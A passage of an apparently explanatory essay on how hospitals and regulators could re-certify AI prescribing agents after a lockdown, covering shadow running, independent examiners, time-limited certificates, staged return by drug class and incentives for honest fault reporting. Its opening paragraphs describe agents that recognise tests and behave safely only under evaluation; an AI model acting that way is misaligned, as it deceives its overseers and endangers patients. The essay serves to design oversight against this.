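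These tests did not involve prescribing, and a model that recognises a test when asked may not behave differently because of it. But the problem appears to be growing. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report*, a review by a large group of experts, concluded that models were more often distinguishing tests from real use. In September, Syed and colleagues described detecting agents that behave safely only under evaluation as a largely unsolved problem.

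An agent can behave differently in tests without intending to deceive, because test records are often tidier than real ones, with fewer duplicate results and no irrelevant letters. An agent could check kidney function more carefully when given a short, clean record than it would in a busy clinic.

Examiners can make the test harder to distinguish from live work by using real records with the names removed, and by giving the test system the same tool names and response times as the live one. They can also compare the agent's behaviour in the test with its earlier behaviour on the ward. Suppose an agent opens the latest creatinine result before 99% of anticoagulant orders in the test, but opened it before only 90% of similar orders on the ward. If the repair doesn't explain the gap, the test isn't measuring how the agent normally works.

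### Shadow running and an independent examiner

During shadow running, the agent works on live cases, but software records its orders instead of carrying them out. If the software returns the usual confirmations, the agent has little evidence that the orders aren't real. Shadow running also reveals local problems that a central test would miss, such as a laboratory connection that works at one hospital but not at another. Zavaleta-Monestel and colleagues argue for this kind of local evaluation because formularies, staffing and record quality differ between hospitals.

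Clinicians should write their own orders before they see the agent's. When the orders differ, a reviewer should judge them without knowing which is the agent's, since the clinician may be wrong.

Shadow running can't show how the agent's decision would have affected the patient when the clinician chooses differently. If the agent would have stopped a drug but the clinician continues it, the patient's later results reflect the clinician's choice. Shadow running also can't show whether clinicians will become less careful once the agent's orders are carried out.

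The examiner should be independent of the developer and should choose the cases, run the tests and keep the raw results. AECL's conduct shows why this independence is needed. Leveson and Turner report that at a 1987 meeting, the company's representative told clinics that its tests were not documented and that an independent evaluation of the software "might not be possible". He mentioned two outside experts but couldn't name them. When AECL later sent test results to the FDA, a reviewer noticed that they appeared to prove the repair didn't work. AECL said that a technician had filled in the form incorrectly, and it repeated the test. A separate safety analysis demanded by the FDA found four potentially hazardous parts of the machine that the repair plan had left out.

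Utah has started to build some capacity for outside evaluation. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, outside evaluators that it approves will vet new proposals, and auditing firms and academic organisations stress-test the safeguards of agents that start treatment. The same evaluators could examine an agent after a lockdown, as long as the developer does not choose them or tie their pay to the result.

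### The certificate and later changes

A certificate should set specific limits on what an agent may do, rather than simply declare it safe. For example, it might allow version 4.2 of an agent to renew apixaban at an unchanged dose at one named hospital until 30 June, for adults with a recent kidney result and weight, with a pharmacist checking each order before it takes effect. Software could enforce most of these limits, and anyone could tell when the agent had exceeded them.

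The certificate needs an expiry date because an agent's performance can drift. A year is a reasonable starting point for a stable renewal service, and a few months might suit an agent that has just regained access. The certificate should also lapse early if the developer changes the agent, unless the examiner has already approved that kind of change.

The FDA has a system for approving changes in advance, called a predetermined change control plan. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that such a plan contain:

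- a description of the changes the company intends to make
- the methods it will use to develop, test and introduce them
- an assessment of their effects

The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. Under section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the company can then make changes that fit the plan without a new application, as the FDA explained in a webinar. *Small Change* (Baumhardt, 2025) says the plan covers only a limited number of specific modifications. According to *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025), the guidance explains when a change still needs a new submission.

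A hospital could borrow this approach even though the system applies only to medical devices. For example, a developer's plan to connect the agent to more laboratories could require the developer to compare 500 results from each new laboratory with the originals. The agent could use that laboratory's results only if all 500 matched. An examiner can approve this plan in advance because the change is narrow and the test is clear.

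A new version of the underlying language model is much harder to plan for. Many developers build on another company's model, and National Law Review's *Generative AI Is Coming to Medical Devices* notes that the supplier may update it after the product is released. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) adds that these suppliers often reveal little about how they built the model, which makes it hard to attribute an error. If the supplier doesn't say what it changed, the developer can't describe in advance how an update will change the agent's orders. The FDA's paper raises the possibility of master files, which could let a supplier give the agency information that device makers could rely on without seeing.

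Until something like that exists, a new model should be tested as a new version. The developer's contract should require the supplier to keep the certified version available and give notice before withdrawing it. If the supplier changes the model without warning, the agent should go back to drafting orders for clinicians to sign.

To test an update, the developer can run the old and new versions on the same 3,000 cases, and reviewers can read only the orders that differ. If 4% differ, reviewers have 120 orders to read, which takes about four hours at two minutes each. This works well for finding new faults but misses any fault that both versions share, so reviewers should also check a random sample of the orders that match.

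### A staged return, one class of drug at a time

An agent that passes its tests should regain access gradually. This could happen in five stages, separately for each class of drug.

| Stage | What happens to the agent's orders | Who signs before it starts | What the agent must show to move on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow running | Software records them and carries none out | A senior clinician and the head of information security | No severe errors in the agreed number of cases, and behaviour that matches the test |
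| Drafting | The patient's own clinician edits and signs each one | The pharmacy and therapeutics committee | Few drafts that need an important correction |
| Pre-issue review | The agent completes the order, and software holds it until a reviewer approves it | The examiner and the committee | No missed hard stops, and no severe errors in the agreed number of cases |
| Retrospective review | Each order takes effect, and a reviewer checks it the same day | The examiner, the committee and any regulator whose permission the law requires | A stable error rate over several months |
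| Sample review | A reviewer checks a random share, plus a larger share of riskier orders | The same people as for retrospective review | Nothing further, but the certificate still expires |

A pharmacy and therapeutics committee decides which drugs a hospital uses and how. Zavaleta-Monestel and colleagues suggest that hospitals give these existing committees oversight of AI, so that smaller hospitals don't need a new one. The developer's signature should confirm only which version is running and should not count toward permission to restart.

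Drafting and pre-issue review test different things. In drafting, the treating clinician already knows what the order should be, so this stage shows whether the agent follows instructions. In pre-issue review, the agent decides that an order is needed, and the reviewer may never have met the patient. This is closer to how the agent would work alone, but automation bias is also most likely here. The hospital can check its reviewers by occasionally adding a faulty order that software will block even if they approve it.

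How far an agent advances through the review stages should depend on the drug. An agent that renews loratadine might reach sample review within a few months, since a wrong renewal does little harm. Retrospective review can't prevent a dangerous first dose, so an agent that chooses insulin doses from a patient's notes should stay at pre-issue review indefinitely. Apixaban renewals fall between the two and might move to retrospective review if a hard stop requires recent test results and the reviewer reads each order before the patient is likely to collect the drug.

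### What sends an agent back, and when it loses access for good

If the agent's error rate triggers an alarm, the agent should go back one stage for the affected class of drug while investigators find out whether the rise is real. After a single severe error, reviewers should check every order in that class before it takes effect, until they know whether the cause will recur. If the agent exceeds its scope, a hard stop fails or a repaired fault returns, a new lockdown should start and the agent should have to qualify again from the beginning. For a repaired fault that returns, the examiner should also explain why the earlier tests missed it.

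Permanent withdrawal is harder to define for software than for a doctor. A company can change the model, rename the product and apply again. The hospital or regulator should therefore be clear about whether it is rejecting the product, the task or the company:

- If the same fault returns after two re-certifications, the product should lose access for the affected task. A replacement would need first approval, with the whole history disclosed.
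- If nobody can find the cause of a severe fault or build a safeguard against it, the task should go back to clinicians until the technology changes.
- If the company hides an injury, alters a log or runs a version it didn't declare, every product it makes should lose access. Tests depend on honest records, so better test scores can't solve this problem.

A deadline for re-certification would also help. If an agent hasn't qualified within, say, 12 months of a lockdown, the hospital should close the case and plan staffing as if the agent will not return. Otherwise the hospital may stay short of clinicians for a year or more because the repair always seems nearly ready.

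### Utah's "digital residency"

After medical school, American doctors spend at least three years in residency, treating patients under supervision that lightens as they improve. In slides for its medical board, the State of Utah listed four possible long-term models for regulating medical AI. In one, which resembles physician licensing, the FDA would evaluate an AI's training, the state would monitor a "digital residency", and the state's licensing division would keep enforcing the rules afterwards. The other models rely on collaboration with a physician, clinical trials, or monitoring the AI throughout its life. In the slides, the state asks the board to help assess all four but doesn't explain how a residency would work.

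The FDA is considering a related approach. According to *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026), the agency's August paper models it on medical training, licensing, supervised practice and periodic re-evaluation. A device would first undergo standard tests of knowledge and safe behaviour. The company would then confirm the results under clinical conditions, for example through shadow running or a prospective study. The argument is that no one can test every situation a doctor or an AI might meet, so the examiner has to sample.

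The comparison with doctors supports increasing an agent's independence gradually, based on real cases, but it has limits. After an agent passes, an update can replace it overnight, whereas a resident who passes is still the same person next year. Examiners can also infer a good deal from a doctor's general competence, since someone who handles complicated heart failure well will usually notice an absurd dose of potassium. An agent that handles heart failure equally well may miss the dose, because its abilities can be uneven in ways that seem strange to people. Finally, a newly qualified agent could start work at 20 hospitals on the same morning, while a new doctor treats one patient at a time.

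A digital residency would therefore have to apply to a particular version, task and class of drug, and the agent would have to repeat parts of it after major changes. It would then be much the same as the staged return described above. A general licence would cover untested versions of the agent and drugs it had not been tested on.

It also wouldn't settle what counts as a pass. Lenz criticises the FDA's paper for not discussing how companies should set the requirements that acceptance criteria are based on, and the agency has asked for advice on sample sizes. The legal basis is uncertain. Mondaq's *FDA's Generative AI Discussion Paper Signals A Break From The Past* (2026) argues that the approach would almost certainly need new legislation, while Lenz thinks the changes before a product goes on sale could fit within existing processes. Public comments on the paper give the agency conflicting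 advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

### Is this too slow for software?

Developers can repair software within hours, and some update it every week. If each repair needs months of testing, patients may have to wait for a better agent while clinicians do its work. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce warns in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) that regulation that is too strict or too loose could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment.

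The time re-certification takes depends mostly on how common the orders are. An agent that handles 200,000 renewals a year sees about 550 a day, so it could collect 3,000 shadow cases in less than a week. Reviewers would need about 100 hours to check them. But if only 2% of the renewals are for anticoagulants, collecting 3,000 of those would take about nine months.

The objection is strong for anticoagulants and other less common drugs, but hospitals could pool their evidence. Twenty similar hospitals using the same version could together collect 3,000 anticoagulant cases in two weeks. Each would still need a smaller test of its own connections and workflow. Cooperation also helped with the Therac-25. Clinics, regulators and AECL met in March 1987 and, according to a Canadian regulator, agreed on a plan in one day.

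While the evidence for re-certification accumulates, a locked-down agent can usually still draft orders for clinicians to review, so patients get their drugs, though more slowly. This also makes urgent repairs much safer. A developer that discovers a serious security hole should fix it immediately, and the agent can draft orders until the examiner has tested the new version.

The case for restoring access quickly is weakest just after a serious failure, when the developer is most eager to believe it has found the cause. The clinic in Tyler put its Therac-25 back into service 17 days after the first overdose, and the machine injured another patient within four days. A few more weeks of testing would have cost the clinic money and forced some patients to travel for treatment. When a drug is rarely ordered and no other hospitals can share the work, a hospital may reasonably accept less evidence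 at first, as long as it keeps checking every order before it takes effect.

### Lockdowns can discourage honest reports

If a report can shut down a product for weeks, a company has a reason not to make it. Suppose a lockdown costs the company an amount *L*, and there is a probability *q* that someone else will expose the problem if the company stays silent. Exposure would bring the same lockdown and a penalty, *P*. On cost alone, the company does better to report if:

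*P* > *L* × (1 − *q*) ÷ *q*

If a lockdown costs $500,000 and the chance of exposure is 10%, the penalty has to exceed $4.5 million. At 50%, a penalty just over $500,000 is enough. Making problems easier to discover may therefore work better than raising fines, which a small company might be unable to pay.

When the Therac-25 accidents began, such problems were hard to discover. Leveson and Turner note that manufacturers had to report injuries to the FDA but hospitals did not. AECL wrote to American clinics after the Hamilton overdose without mentioning that a patient had been hurt. It later told Yakima that there had apparently been no similar cases, and Tyler's physicist said the company told him the same. Clinics learned about the accidents mostly from one another. A government study estimated that the FDA knew of fewer than 1% of the deaths, serious injuries and equipment failures in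 hospitals. In 1990, Congress required hospitals to report too.

A regulator can weaken the link between reporting and punishment by basing automatic lockdowns mainly on the record system's own logs, which show any order outside the permitted list whether or not the company reports it. A report from a person would instead start a same-day investigation, and a clinician would decide whether to lock the agent out. This avoids shutting down a service over every report, but someone has to be available to investigate at night and at weekends.

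Since the 1970s, American pilots have been able to report their own mistakes to a confidential system run by NASA. If a pilot reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the aviation regulator will usually waive the penalty, though not for accidents or crimes. A company that promptly reports its agent's fault could similarly avoid a fine and keep its other products running. The agent should still have to pass the same re-certification, because the fault is just as dangerous to patients however the regulator learned about it.

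Hospital staff may also hesitate to report odd orders. A pharmacist who knows that reporting one odd dose will take the agent off the ward for a month may dismiss it as a fluke. A hospital can make reporting easier by keeping enough staff to cover a lockdown, narrowing the lockdown as soon as investigators know which drugs are affected, and telling the pharmacist what investigators found.
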